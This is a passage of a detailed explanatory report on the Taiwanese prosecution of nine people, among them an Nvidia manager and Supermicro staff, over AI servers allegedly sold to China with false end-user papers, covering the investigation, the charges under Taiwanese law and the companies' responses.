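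Prosecutors treat Albatron as a victim in this part of the case. Its shares trade publicly, so its shareholders would bear the loss, and prosecutors also charged Lin, Lu and Ho under Taiwan's securities law. Albatron's position in the wider case is awkward because its general manager allegedly used the company to finance the server order and then helped take money out of it.

Lu and Ho have confessed and cooperated with investigators. The Agence France-Presse report in The Korea Times says that the two cooperating defendants admitted all the charges. If that wording is exact, Lu's confession covers his part in the server sales as well as the Albatron money. His evidence could be important in the case against the others, because he allegedly handled Flying Tiger's finances and the introductions to both Chinese buyers. The defence will probably point out that he has a reason to please the prosecutors,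 who have asked the court to treat him leniently.

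## How the investigation uncovered the sales

Investigators started at the export end of the sales chain and worked back towards the companies that had approved the order. The Keelung prosecutors directed three rounds of searches, and the court ordered seven people into custody.

| Searches | Where | Who went into custody | What the round added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 May 2026 | 12 locations, including the suspects' homes | Yu, Wang (apparently of Long Wins) and Chen | The suspected false export papers |
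| 29 June 2026 | 12 locations, including Supermicro's Taiwan office, Albatron and Chief Telecom | Lin and Wang of Supermicro, Lu of Albatron | Suspicion that insiders had helped |
| 24 July 2026 | Chang's home and workplace | Chang of Nvidia | Nvidia's part in the approval |

### Customs officers or a drug inquiry

The best-supported starting point is the shipment of 56 servers that never left Taiwan. 葉 (2026), in *快訊／海削6.8億！74台輝達B300走私中國 檢起訴9人最重求刑6年*, reports that the shipment was discovered because customs officers requested an SHTC permit. According to a Bloomberg report cited by 張柏源 (2026) in *員工走私AI晶片至中國遭逮捕起訴 輝達「私下求助台灣官員、台積電遭拒」*, the coast guard intercepted and seized the 56 servers in May. The two accounts are compatible, since customs officers could have raised the alarm before the coast guard seized the servers.

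The customs query probably came some time before the first searches, because the exporters allegedly answered it with imitation Supermicro web pages, which would have taken time to make.

三立新聞網 reports instead that the coast guard cracked the case, which grew out of a drug investigation. This is plausible because the coast guard investigates drug smuggling and Keelung is a port. A drug inquiry could have led officers to a freight company or a suspicious cargo that turned out to contain servers.

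But the prosecutors' statements do not seem to support the drug story. Taipei Times and Newsday mention forged documents and servers in their accounts of the prosecutors' May announcement, but not drugs, and 葉's account of the indictment mentions only the customs query. The 三立新聞網 article also counts two rounds of searches when there were three, so its account of the investigation is not very careful. The drug story remains an unconfirmed claim by one outlet. Even if it is true, it may explain only how the coast guard came across the suspects, and customs officers may still have been the ones who stopped the servers.

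*輝達晶片伺服器銷中港澳 檢搜美超微等3公司聲押3人* (王, 2026), a report on the June searches, put the number of servers seized in the first round at 50, while the indictment refers to 56. The earlier figure may have been rounded, or investigators may have found six more servers later. Six servers would be worth over $3 million at the American price.

### The coast guard's investigation branch

Taiwan's coast guard, which searched the offices of a server manufacturer, is responsible for investigating smuggling through ports and along the coast. Officers in its investigation branch (偵防分署) do detective work on land.

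Prosecutors lead criminal investigations in Taiwan and can direct officers from other agencies. TechNews reported in *檢調擴大偵辦 AI 伺服器走私中港澳案，搜索青雲、是方與美超微台灣分公司* (2026) that the Keelung prosecutors directed the branch's Keelung team and other units in the June searches. The coast guard therefore gathered evidence for the prosecutors, who decided whom to investigate and charge.

三立新聞網's *輝達內鬼現形！羈押7被告還原共犯結構 從上游到下游都有中共內鬼* describes the case as a joint investigation by Taiwan and the US. However, 王 and TechNews mention only Taiwanese agencies in their accounts of the June searches, and it is unclear what the US contributed.

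### May: the exporters

On 20 May investigators searched 12 locations and questioned three suspects and several witnesses. The next day prosecutors announced that they were seeking to detain the three suspects, whom they did not name. They accused the three of buying Supermicro servers in Taiwan and exporting them with false documents, knowing that US rules barred such sales to China.

王 later gave the suspects' surnames as Yu, Wang and Chen, and described them as heads or de facto heads of companies. They appear to be three of the current defendants: Yu of the customs clearance firm Chance See International, Wang of the trading company Long Wins, and the president of Flying Tiger. This match is based on surnames and positions, but it is consistent with the later indictment.

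Investigators also seized more than NT$9 million, about US$280,000. They now had the hardware and some of the people allegedly involved in exporting it. At this point the publicly stated suspicion was forgery, and prosecutors had not accused anyone at Supermicro or Nvidia. They still had to explain how a server reseller had obtained so many servers it was not allowed to resell.

### Detention without outside contact

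Reports call this form of custody 羈押禁見, which means detention with a ban on visits. Under Taiwan's Code of Criminal Procedure, prosecutors must ask a judge for it, and they have 24 hours after an arrest to do so. The judge has to find strong grounds for suspicion and a further reason to hold the person, such as a risk that the suspect will:

- run away
- destroy or forge evidence
- agree on a story with accomplices or witnesses

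If contact with other people would create the same risks, the judge can also ban visits, letters and parcels. A detention order is not a finding of guilt, and suspects can still see their defence lawyers. A judge may restrict those meetings if there is evidence that they would lead to collusion or the destruction of evidence.

Suspects can be detained for up to two months during an investigation, and a judge may extend this once by up to two more. For the suspects detained in May, the first two months would have ended in late July, and a full extension would have ended in late September. Prosecutors filed the indictment on 24 August, so they would have needed an extension to hold them until then.

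Keeping suspects apart was particularly useful in this case because prosecutors allege that people at several companies had told the same false story about a data centre. Investigators could compare the answers of suspects who could not speak to one another. But isolation also puts people under pressure to confess. Of the two defendants who confessed, Lu was in custody, while Ho does not seem to have been, since he is not among those reported detained in the three rounds.

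### June: Supermicro, Albatron and Chief Telecom

On 29 June investigators searched Supermicro's Asia-Pacific headquarters in New Taipei, the offices of Albatron and Chief Telecom, and the homes of people connected with them. They brought in six people for questioning: four Supermicro sales employees, an Albatron manager and someone from Chief Telecom.

The prosecutors questioned them through the night and, in the early hours of 30 June, asked the court to detain Lin and Wang of Supermicro and Lu of Albatron. According to 王, the prosecutors feared that the three would destroy evidence and collude with accomplices and witnesses. The court held a hearing that evening and granted the request, citing a risk of flight and collusion, according to 三立新聞網's *美超微台灣業務涉假文件出口輝達高階AI伺服器至中港澳！3高層羈押禁見* (2026).

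Another man surnamed Wang was released on bail of NT$100,000 (about US$3,100), and a woman surnamed Chu on NT$50,000. Neither appears to be among the nine defendants, because the two indicted Wangs match the two already in custody. The report accounts for only five of the six people questioned. The sixth may have been Tsai, the Chief Telecom project manager prosecutors later charged, but 王 does not identify the employee from that company.

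Prosecutors now suspected breach of trust as well as forgery. They could look to the export papers for how servers left Taiwan, and to the sellers' staff and records for how Flying Tiger had obtained them. All three companies searched were likely to hold such evidence about the sales.

葉 reports that prosecutors suspect Supermicro staff earned performance bonuses from the sale, which would give them another possible motive. A salesperson could then have profited from the order even without a share of Flying Tiger's gains. Bonuses are a normal part of sales work, however, and receiving one does not show that an employee knew where the servers were going.

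By this time nine people were under investigation, according to an Agence France-Presse report that 台灣產經新聞網 cited in *台灣拘留輝達員工，調查AI晶片走私案* (2026). That number matches the three people detained in May plus the six questioned in June. The nine people whom prosecutors indicted in August, including Chang, were not the same nine.

### July: the Nvidia manager

Investigators searched Chang's home and workplace on Friday 24 July and took him in for questioning. Prosecutors announced this the following Tuesday, in a statement that gave his surname but not his employer. Local media identified him as an Nvidia employee, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan detains Nvidia employee in Super Micro probe, Taiwan media says* (2026).

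The court agreed to detain Chang without outside contact, bringing the number of detainees to seven (劉, 2026, *高階輝達AI晶片違法轉售中、港、澳! 輝達經理等7嫌遭押*). A person close to the case told Agence France-Presse that prosecutors saw a risk of flight, destruction of evidence and collusion.

The earlier arrests may have led investigators to Chang. 三立新聞網 reports that they got into the phones of the six people already in custody, recovered conversations and compared them with documents, which pointed to someone inside Nvidia. The content of the messages is not public. They could be valuable evidence of what Chang knew, but a message showing that he helped with the order would not by itself prove that he knew it was false.

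In July, 三立新聞網 reported that Chang was suspected of colluding with Supermicro's Wang and issuing false documents. But in published accounts of the indictment, Lin allegedly helped contact Chang, while Wang's reported role was finding a buyer and sharing in the proceeds. Prosecutors may have revised their theory as they examined the evidence, or the July report may have confused the two sales managers.

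### From 56 stopped servers to 74 sold

In late July, foreign news agencies were still reporting that the case involved about 50 servers, roughly the number seized. The indictment a month later described an order for 130, of which 74 had allegedly already gone to China. Much of the scheme's alleged scale therefore became public only at the end of the investigation, although prosecutors may have known about it for weeks.

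It is unclear exactly how investigators established the figure of 74, but once they had the sales records, they could see that Flying Tiger had received 130 servers. They had seized 56, so if none were running at Chief Telecom, 74 were unaccounted for. Export papers, payments and the suspects' messages could have helped show where those had gone, and Lu's cooperation may have helped identify the buyers.

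Stopping the shipment kept 56 servers in Taiwan. It also mattered because the sellers might otherwise have gone on believing that the other 74 were in a Taiwanese data centre.

### Did Supermicro's cooperation lead to the arrests?

Supermicro has reportedly said that its cooperation with the authorities led to the arrests. The order of events makes this hard to accept for the first three arrests, which were of people on the buying and exporting side. Investigators made those arrests in May, at about the time they seized the servers, and prosecutors credit customs officers with stopping the shipment. Supermicro could have provided information privately before then, but the published accounts of the May searches do not mention this.

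The claim is more plausible for the June arrests. Supermicro would have had the end-user declaration, the delivery records and its employees' correspondence, which could have helped investigators identify Lin and Wang. Prosecutors had reason to search its office even if management was helping, because they accuse the two men of deceiving their employer and needed to secure evidence before the men could remove it.

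The recovered phone messages are the only reported explanation of how investigators reached Chang. Supermicro also had good reason to stress its cooperation, because US prosecutors had charged its co-founder in a separate smuggling case in March. On the available evidence, the company may have helped the investigation but probably did not start it.

### The case in court

The case was before the district court by mid-November, according to 張柏源. As of early December 2026, there were no published reports of a verdict, of pleas entered in court, of when the court would hear evidence, or of whether the seven detained defendants had been released on bail.

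Detention limits restart once a case reaches court. A judge can initially order up to three months, then extend detention by up to two months at a time. A trial court can grant three extensions for offences with a maximum sentence of ten years or less, which appears to cover all the charges here. Defendants whom the court kept in custody from late August could remain there until about late May 2027, but the court would have had to grant the first extension in late November.

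Lu and Ho confessed during the investigation, so the court still has to examine the evidence against them. Taiwanese law does not allow a conviction based solely on a confession by the defendant or an accomplice. Lu's statements could therefore support the case against the other defendants, but prosecutors would also need independent evidence, such as the messages, payment records or documents.

Nvidia disputes the case against Chang and privately raised its concerns with Taiwanese officials, who replied that they could not intervene. Chen Po-chun (陳伯均), a spokesman for the Keelung prosecutors, said his office had not known about the contacts.

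### The wanted head of Flying Tiger

The de facto head of Flying Tiger, surnamed Chen, was already wanted when prosecutors announced the indictment, 三立新聞網 reported. No arrest had been reported by early December, and his whereabouts are not publicly known. If he has left Taiwan, getting him back could be difficult because Taiwan has extradition treaties with few countries.

Most of the alleged profit is missing too. 葉 reports that investigators seized a little over US$457,000 and NT$39.32 million in suspected criminal proceeds. Together that is about US$1.7 million, or 8% of the US$21.2 million the server sales allegedly earned. Some of the seized money may belong to the related case, in which Lin, Lu and Ho allegedly shared about NT$22 million of the money taken from Albatron.

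The Central News Agency attributes the whole gain to the fugitive, but 葉 writes that the fugitive and Flying Tiger's president obtained it together. If 葉 is right, the president, who is already before the court, may know where some of the money went.

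## The charges and their basis in Taiwanese law

Prosecutors brought the charges over the servers under Taiwan's Criminal Code and the charges over Albatron's money under the Securities and Exchange Act. No defendant is charged with illegal export.

| Charge | Defendants | Provision | Prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of trust | Chang, Lin, Lu, Tsai, Yu, Flying Tiger's president Chen and the two Wangs | Criminal Code, Article 342 | Up to 5 years |
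| Forgery | The same eight | Criminal Code, probably Articles 210, 215 and 216 | Up to 5 years, or up to 3 for some documents |
| Aggravated breach of trust | Ho, Lin and Lu | Securities and Exchange Act, Article 171 | 3 to 10 years |

News reports on the indictment do not give article numbers for the forgery charge, so the table lists the provisions that best fit the alleged conduct.

### Breach of trust

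Article 342 applies to someone who:

1. manages another person's affairs
2. acts against the duty that comes with that task
3. intends to gain an unlawful benefit, for themselves or a third party, or to harm the person they act for
4. causes damage to that person's property or other interests

The maximum is five years in prison and a fine of NT$500,000, about US$16,000. Attempts are also punishable.

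Prosecutors often use the breach of trust article against disloyal employees. In a case described in 臺灣高雄地方檢察署's *雄檢偵辦頎○公司營業秘密遭侵害案偵查終結* (2019), Kaohsiung prosecutors charged ten former managers and employees over technology secrets they had allegedly taken to a new employer. The charges included breach of trust and offences under the Trade Secrets Act. That act was written for such conduct, whereas the Keelung prosecutors are relying on general offences for the server sales.

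The most likely victims in the Keelung case are Nvidia, which employed Chang, and Supermicro, which employed Lin and Wang. Both companies relied on their staff to report honestly on customers. Chang allegedly broke that duty by telling his managers the verification was complete when he knew the site could not run the servers.

Nobody has reported a payment to Chang, but prosecutors do not need one to convict him, because an unlawful benefit to a third party is enough. 三村, who summarised the prosecutors' document, writes that two main figures gained US$21.2 million after deducting the purchase price, which confirms that the figure is profit and not the full amount the buyers paid. The summary also supports 葉's report that Flying Tiger's president and its fugitive head made the money together.

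Yu, the customs broker, and Wang of Long Wins did not manage Nvidia's or Supermicro's affairs. But under Article 31 of the Criminal Code, someone who joins in an offence that requires a special position can be guilty of it without holding that position, although the court may reduce the sentence. This rule would also cover Flying Tiger's president.

Lu's position is less clear. He managed Albatron's affairs as its general manager, and he may have harmed the company by risking its money on Flying Tiger's order. But he also allegedly helped Lin deceive Supermicro, which would make him an outsider to Lin's offence. The same uncertainty applies to Tsai at Chief Telecom.

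Prosecutors can bring a breach of trust case without a complaint from the victim, unless the accused and the victim are relatives. They therefore did not need Nvidia's agreement to charge Chang.

### The allegedly false documents

The Chinese term for the forgery charge, 偽造文書, covers several offences. Article 210 prohibits making or altering a private document in someone else's name without permission, and carries up to five years in prison. Article 215 prohibits people from knowingly putting false information in documents they produce as part of their work, and carries up to three years. Under Article 216, anyone who uses such a document faces the same penalty as the person who made it.

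The end-user declaration fits Article 215 better. Flying Tiger's real president filled it in for his own company, so the document was genuine even if its contents were false. The same applies to the false statement that the two Chens allegedly gave Supermicro's Taiwan branch to obtain the second delivery. The defence could argue that an occasional declaration to a supplier is not the kind of work document that Article 215 covers.

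The data centre paperwork is harder to classify. 三立新聞網 calls it a fictitious lease, which would be a forgery under Article 210 if someone drew it up in Chief Telecom's name without permission. In 葉's account, a real quotation was passed off as a lease, which would be misleading but probably not forgery.

Two other sets of documents went to customs. In May, Taiwan News, citing Taiwan's Central News Agency, reported that the first three suspects had put false information on customs declarations to play down the importance of the technology. The alleged lie was therefore about the goods themselves as well as their destination. Article 215 could apply to a broker or exporter who knowingly files such a declaration.

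The imitation Supermicro web pages are the clearest example of forgery under Article 210, because someone allegedly created them in Supermicro's name. The Criminal Code treats electronic records as documents, so the article covers web pages as well as paper.

To meet the harm requirement for forgery, a document only has to be capable of harming the public or another person, even if it caused no actual damage. A fake specification given to a customs officer easily meets that test. Forgery may be easier to prove than breach of trust against the defendants who handled the export papers.

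When a single act breaks several criminal provisions, Taiwanese courts sentence under the most serious one. This may be why prosecutors asked for five years rather than ten for people accused of both offences.

### The money taken from Albatron

The charge against Ho, Lin and Lu is almost certainly aggravated breach of trust under the securities law. Both 三村, who worked from the prosecutors' document, and Focus Taiwan, which worked from their statement, give that charge. Some English-language reports describe it as embezzlement instead. The Korea Times wrote that prosecutors charged three defendants with embezzlement, and TaiwanPlus' *Nvidia Manager Among Nine Indicted Over China Chip Sales* mentioned embezzlement of more than US$1 million.

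The confusion may come from 掏空 (hollowing out a company), a word that Chinese-language reports use for the alleged conduct and that can describe either embezzlement or breach of trust. In law, embezzlement means keeping property one already holds for someone else, while breach of trust means abusing a position.

The choice of word does not affect the penalty, because Article 171 treats both in the same clause. The clause applies to a director, supervisor or manager of a company that has issued securities under the Act. The person must have:

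- acted against their duties or embezzled company assets
- intended to benefit themselves or a third party
- caused the company a loss of at least NT$5 million

The alleged loss of NT$39.16 million is almost eight times that threshold. Lu fits the description directly because he was Albatron's general manager, while Lin and Ho can be liable for joining in his offence.

The penalty is three to ten years in prison, with a possible fine of NT$10 million to NT$200 million. If the offenders gain NT$100 million or more, the minimum sentence rises to seven years. The Albatron money is well below that threshold, although the server sales allegedly brought in almost seven times as much. Prosecutors treated the two as separate matters, so the securities case does not include the larger sum.

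A defendant convicted under this clause can avoid prison despite its three-year minimum sentence. In April 2026, the Taipei District Court sentenced the former chairman of a listed manufacturer under the same clause to one year and ten months, suspended for five years on condition that he pay compensation. The judges must have found grounds to reduce the sentence below the minimum.

A rule in the Act could help Lu and Ho in the same way. It reduces the sentences of defendants who confess during the investigation and voluntarily hand over all their criminal proceeds, and reduces them further if the confession leads investigators to other offenders. Halving the minimum sentence would bring it to 18 months, and Taiwanese courts can suspend sentences of up to two years. It is unclear whether the two men have handed over everything they received.

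The four invoices could also have led to a charge under the Business Entity Accounting Act, which makes it a crime to knowingly issue false accounting documents. News reports do not mention such a charge.

### Why breaking US export rules is not a crime in Taiwan

Article 1 of the Criminal Code allows punishment only for acts that the law expressly made criminal when they took place. For Taiwanese courts, that law must be Taiwan's own. The US Commerce Department can restrict re-exports from Taiwan, but breaking US export rules is not in itself a crime in Taiwan because the legislature has not made it one.

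American officials could still pursue the same conduct under US law. But they would need the defendants in the United States to try them, and Taiwan has no extradition treaty with the US.

The US rules are part of the facts of the Keelung case. Because of them, Nvidia and Supermicro asked who would use the servers, and a false answer could harm both companies. In May, Taipei Times reported that the first suspects were accused of shipping servers "in contravention of US trade rules", but even then the offence under investigation was forgery.

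TaiwanPlus lists "illegal exports" among the charges, but neither 三村 nor Focus Taiwan does. The prosecutors called the exports illegal in their statement, which probably explains the mistake.

Many headlines use the word "smuggling", but it is not one of the charges. Taiwan's Smuggling Penalty Act sets a sentence of up to seven years in prison for taking certain banned goods in or out of the country. The government decides which goods the Act covers. These are mainly things like weapons and drugs, and don't normally include computer servers.

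### The Foreign Trade Act and the SHTC permit

Taiwan has its own export controls under Article 13 of the Foreign Trade Act. Exporters need a permit to send strategic high-tech commodities abroad, whatever the destination. They must also declare the use and the end user truthfully, and may not change either without permission. The International Trade Administration, part of the economics ministry, runs the system.

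The SHTC list largely follows the European Union's list of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Additional lists apply to certain destinations, and a catch-all rule covers unlisted goods that might help make missiles or nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

According to 三村, an application must include an end-use guarantee, a checklist for suspicious transactions, the sales documents, the product's specifications and information on the end user. To apply to export the 56 servers, the exporters would therefore have had to either tell the government who was going to use them or repeat the false story they had told Supermicro in more detail.

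The penalties depend on where the goods go. The ministry's list of restricted destinations has long included Iran, Iraq, North Korea, Cuba, Sudan, Syria and mainland China. China's entry has been much narrower than the others and has applied to chipmaking equipment such as lithography and etching machines.

Under Article 27, sending controlled goods to a restricted destination without a permit carries up to five years in prison and a fine of up to NT$3 million. Sending them anywhere else without a permit is not a crime, but the authorities can impose a fine of NT$60,000 to NT$3 million, suspend the company's right to trade for up to a year, or cancel its registration as an importer and exporter.

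The maximum fine, NT$3 million (about US$94,000), is about a third of the alleged gain on one server. Maximum fines for all four batches that allegedly left Taiwan would have totaled about US$377,000, less than 2% of the US$21.2 million the sales allegedly earned.

### Did the B300 servers need a permit?

It is unclear whether the servers were on the SHTC list. The best evidence that they were is that customs officers asked for a permit for the 56 servers bound for Japan. The exporters also allegedly tried to play down the technology on the customs declarations, which suggests they feared a truthful description would bring the servers under the controls.

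But a request for a permit does not prove that the goods needed one. Officers may ask for a permit, or for proof that none is needed, because they are unsure how to classify the goods. The imitation web pages could have been an attempt to provide that proof.

The best evidence that the servers did not need a permit is the EU control list, on which Taiwan's is based. The Next Web wrote that the EU list does not cover advanced AI accelerators, which include the B300. Russia had vetoed controls on them in the Wassenaar Arrangement, the international group that coordinates such lists.

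The EU list covers powerful computers, but its performance measure differs from the one in the US rules. It is based on calculations with 64-bit numbers, which scientists use for precise simulations. In recent editions the threshold is 70 trillion operations per second, weighted by processor type. Nvidia designed the B300 for the shorter numbers used in AI, so eight of the chips together perform only about 10 trillion 64-bit operations per second. The server's ordinary processors probably don't add enough to reach the threshold. A B300 server can therefore be far above the US limit but below the EU one.

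A server can also be listed for another reason, such as its encryption functions. Taiwan may have classified these servers that way, but published accounts of the case do not give a category.

If the servers were on the list, all the routes required a permit. The penalties for shipping without one would have differed:

| Route | Servers | Permit needed if listed | Penalty without a permit |
|---|---|---|---|
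| Directly to China | 16 | Yes | Prison if China's entry covered servers, otherwise a fine |
| To Indonesia | 50 | Yes | Fine |
| To Japan | 8 sent, 56 stopped | Yes | Fine |

Prosecutors could have argued that the servers sent to Indonesia and Japan were really bound for China, but that would have helped their case only if China's entry covered servers.

何's statement that exporting the servers to China was not directly illegal in Taiwan is correct if the servers were not on the list. If they were, exporting them without a permit would have broken Taiwanese law, even if the only penalty was a fine.

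### Why there was no export charge

The prosecutors have not publicly explained why they did not use the Foreign Trade Act. The most likely reason is that the Act did not make the alleged exports a crime, because either the servers were not on the list or China's entry did not cover them.

Article 27 also could not have applied to the 56 stopped servers, even if they had been on their way to a restricted destination, because their export was never completed. Taiwanese law punishes an attempt only where the provision on the offence covers attempts, and Article 27 does not.

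A later change in the law would not help prosecutors, because a new offence or a heavier penalty cannot apply to earlier acts. The trade authorities could still impose a fine if they decided that the exporters had needed a permit.

Prosecutors could also have considered fraud, which carries up to five years in prison, or up to seven when at least three people commit it together. Fraud in Taiwan involves obtaining property or a financial benefit by deception, and courts look for a loss to the victim. A loss would be difficult to show here because Supermicro, though allegedly deceived into selling the servers, was paid for them. A breach of trust charge lets prosecutors focus on the duties the employees owed their companies.

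### The sentences sought

Prosecutors asked the court to give Chang and three other defendants the statutory maximum of five years, 王 reported. Associated Press' *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026) gives the same figure. Neither report names the three defendants grouped with Chang. Prosecutors requested leniency for Lu and Ho, who confessed. Neither report gives a specific sentencing request for the remaining three of the nine.

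Prosecutors based their sentencing request for Chang partly on his conduct after the alleged offence, which they described as "a clearly poor attitude". Taiwanese judges may consider a defendant's attitude when sentencing. But Chang has a right to deny the charges, and if he is innocent, what prosecutors call evasiveness may have been an attempt to defend himself.

TaiwanPlus and the headline of 葉's article both give six years as the heaviest sentence prosecutors requested. That is above the maximum for a single count of breach of trust or forgery, so it cannot be the request that 王 and the Associated Press describe.

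The six-year figure could be correct for Lin. The securities offence carries up to ten years, and prosecutors want leniency for the other two people charged with it, Lu and Ho. Prosecutors may have asked for six years for Lin on that charge, or for his two cases together. Neither 王 nor Focus Taiwan reports this, so five years remains the better-supported figure for the server case.

The court does not have to follow any of these requests. It can acquit a defendant, or impose a lighter or heavier sentence within the limits of the law.

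### What prosecutors must prove about intent

Breach of trust and forgery require intent, so carelessness, such as failing to ask for a lease or check the power supply, would not by itself make Chang guilty of either. Prosecutors must show that he knew the declared use was false, or at least saw that it probably was and accepted it. They must also show that he meant to bring someone an unlawful benefit or to harm Nvidia.

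The prosecutors' claim that the defendants were "fully aware" of the companies' controls helps to show that they knew their duties, but they could still have believed that the customer had met the requirements. Messages between the defendants, or evidence that Chang knew a Chinese company was paying, would help the prosecution much more.

A trader outside the companies could instead argue that he thought he was dealing in ordinary surplus stock. To convict the outsiders of breach of trust, prosecutors must show that the outsiders knew employees were betraying their companies and joined in. Proof that Yu or Long Wins' Wang knew the servers were going to China would not be enough, because sending a server there may not have been a crime in Taiwan. 葉 reports that Long Wins' Wang attended the inspection at Chief Telecom, which would make the surplus-stock defence hard to believe from him.

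Supermicro's Wang allegedly joined the scheme long after Flying Tiger's president had filled in the declaration, and he would not normally be responsible for forgeries completed before he joined. According to Focus Taiwan, the Chens' second false statement came after Wang's alleged deal with Lin, so prosecutors might connect him with that one. They could also argue that he had a duty to warn Supermicro and took money to keep quiet.

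### What prosecutors must prove about harm

Harm may be the hardest part of the breach of trust case. The sellers received the purchase price, and Flying Tiger made its profit from Chinese buyers, not from the sellers. On a simple view of the accounts, Supermicro gained from the sale.

In the statement Taipei Times quoted, prosecutors wrote that the scheme increased "corporate compliance costs" and severely damaged Taiwan's international image. Damage to the country's image may influence the sentence, but it is not damage to Nvidia or Supermicro. Article 342 mentions "other interests" as well as property, but Taiwan's Supreme Court has generally taken the phrase to mean economic interests, including expected future gains.

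The compliance costs are therefore more relevant. Prosecutors could point to the money the companies spent investigating the order and tightening their checks. The defence could reply that these costs resulted from the companies' own decisions after the sale, and that a company in this business needs good controls anyway.

A stronger argument may be that the sale exposed the companies to penalties in the US, where civil fines for an export violation can reach twice the value of the transaction. The 74 servers cost roughly $37 million, so fines could reach about $74 million. The court would have to decide whether the risk of a fine counts as damage or whether a company must actually lose money.

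Even if the judges find no damage, they could convict the defendants of attempted breach of trust. Prosecutors would have to prove the intent and the breach of duty, and the judges could reduce the sentence because the offence was incomplete.

Nvidia's general counsel has said under oath that the company found no wrongdoing by Chang. This could make the prosecutors' task harder, because Nvidia is the alleged victim and may not help them prove that Chang harmed it. The court can still reach its own conclusion from other evidence.

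### Singapore's fraud case

Singapore faced a similar problem in 2025. It has its own controls on strategic goods but does not enforce US export rules that go beyond them. On 27 February, its prosecutors charged three men, two Singaporeans and a Chinese national, with fraud over servers believed to contain Nvidia chips.

The alleged lie was much like the one in Keelung. Prosecutors accused the two Singaporeans of conspiring to deceive a server supplier by promising that the equipment would go only to authorised end users. They accused the Chinese national of making a false claim about the end user in a separate purchase in 2023. K. Shanmugam, then Singapore's minister for home affairs and law, said in March 2025 that Dell and Supermicro had supplied the servers to companies in Singapore, which sent them on to Malaysia. He said the authorities did not yet know whether Malaysia was the final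 destination.

The Singaporean offence, fraud by false representation, fits such a case better than the Taiwanese charges. It focuses on the dishonest statement and the intention behind it, so prosecutors do not have to show that the supplier lost money. They also do not have to show that an insider was involved, since a buyer who lies to a supplier commits the offence alone. In Taiwan, the breach of trust charge against Flying Tiger's president requires proof that someone inside one of the companies broke a duty.

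The possible punishment is also much heavier, at up to 20 years in prison. Even the securities charge in the Keelung case, which is not about the exports, carries a maximum of 10 years.

The Singapore court postponed the case several times in 2025 while police examined documents and waited for information from abroad. Its status in late 2026 is unclear, so it is not yet possible to say whether the fraud charges will be more successful than the breach of trust charges in Keelung.

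## What Nvidia, Supermicro and the other companies said and changed

Keelung prosecutors charged nine people and no companies. The Next Web noted that Nvidia and Supermicro have both attributed the matter to individuals rather than company policy.

On the day of the indictment, Nvidia spokesperson Patrick Rutherford wrote that the company would work with Taiwan's authorities "to help them resolve the allegations as quickly as possible", the Associated Press reported. He neither defended nor criticised Chang. Nvidia's general counsel defended Chang under oath in December.

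After the first arrests in May, Supermicro said its cooperation had led to the seizure of 50 servers. It said it had sold them to an authorised reseller and that someone had then obtained them by deception, according to a Reuters report in The Standard's *Super Micro says two Taiwan staff detained in probe*. It also argued that it had reviewed the original sale more strictly than government rules required, and that manufacturers could not directly control later resales (translated in Washinmura's *Supermicro* (2026)).

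The indictment weakens that argument. Prosecutors allege that a manager in Supermicro's own sales office helped Flying Tiger prepare its false paperwork, which would mean the deception began before any server reached the distributor. Supermicro may not have known this in May, before investigators detained Lin and Wang.

After those detentions, Supermicro's chief revenue officer, Matt Thauberger, told customers in a letter published as *Taiwan Business Update* (2026) that the authorities had confirmed the company was not a target. He denied that anyone had "raided" its offices and said the company had arranged access to four employees' desks and devices. Prosecutors listed Supermicro's office among the places they searched. Both accounts can be true, since officers can search an office with the owner's help.

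Thauberger wrote on 1 July that the cooperation had lasted "several months", which would mean it began before the first searches on 20 May. That would make Supermicro's claim to have helped with the first arrests more believable, but the timing comes from the company itself.

The Associated Press and The Next Web reported the American companies' positions but no response from Albatron or Chief Telecom. Both companies are publicly traded in Taiwan, where they must disclose events that could significantly affect shareholders. The detention of a general manager would normally qualify.

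Supermicro's shares fell by 8% in US trading around the time of the July letter, according to Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro denies that its offices were raided by Taiwanese authorities*. The company was also dealing with the US charges against its co-founder, so the Keelung investigation may not explain the whole fall.

### Did the indicted employees lose their jobs?

Supermicro put all four employees questioned in June, including Lin and Wang, on leave until the Taiwanese investigation ended. By 24 August it was calling Lin and Wang former employees, so they left in the eight weeks after the letter. The exact date is not public.

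何 wrote that Supermicro had dismissed the staff involved. That may be right, but the company had announced separate dismissals four days before the indictment, after a review of the US case, and the article may have combined the two. The phrase "former employees" could also mean that the staff resigned.

There are no published reports that Nvidia has dismissed Chang. Nvidia's general counsel has defended him, so a dismissal for misconduct seems unlikely. It is unclear whether Albatron still employs Lu or whether Chief Telecom still employs Tsai.

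### Supermicro's internal review

Supermicro's main compliance review was about the US case. In a March letter, chief executive Charles Liang called the company a victim of "elaborate schemes" that had deceived its compliance team (Supermicro, 2026). Two independent directors then led an investigation with an outside law firm and forensic accountants.

Supermicro (2026) announced the results on 20 August. The investigators had examined the transactions in the US indictment and those of "a selection of other customers" who bought restricted products. They reported no evidence that:

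- any current member of senior management knew of the alleged smuggling
- Supermicro had directly sold controlled products to known restricted parties or locations
- its past financial statements were unreliable

The second finding covers only direct sales to known restricted parties. The alleged Keelung sale went through a distributor to a Taiwanese company on Nvidia's whitelist, so it could have happened as prosecutors describe without contradicting the review.

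Supermicro dismissed some employees in sales, technical support and business development, and its board adopted all the recommendations for improving export compliance. The company did not publish the recommendations, so it is impossible to tell whether sales staff are still responsible for site inspections.

Gerut (2026) noted in *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* that the announcement did not mention Taiwan. A 2024 review of 11 export transactions had also cleared management, finding no sign that anyone at the company had tried to get around export controls. The co-founder's alleged scheme was under way at the time, according to the dates in the US court records, which is a good reason not to put much weight on a clean result from a sample of transactions.

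Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro says it assisted Taiwanese authorities in server smuggling bust* reported that Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang had publicly called on Supermicro to "improve regulation compliance" a few days before its May statement. Two months later, investigators searched the home of an Nvidia manager.

### Nvidia's shorter customer list

Nvidia cut its list of approved Asian customers by more than half, the Financial Times reported on 13 July, citing three people familiar with the matter. The Standard's *Nvidia halves Asia buyer list in China chip crackdown FT reports* carries a Reuters summary. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, and Nvidia did not immediately comment. Many of the excluded firms were neoclouds, smaller cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. They could reapply after making changes.

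In August The Next Web described the cut as Nvidia's response to the Keelung case. The dates only weakly support this, because the Financial Times published its report 11 days before investigators searched Chang's home. The stricter checks applied to Singapore, Malaysia and Japan, with no mention of Taiwan. *Nvidia builds a white list* (Constantin, 2026) attributed them to pressure from Washington after a series of smuggling cases.

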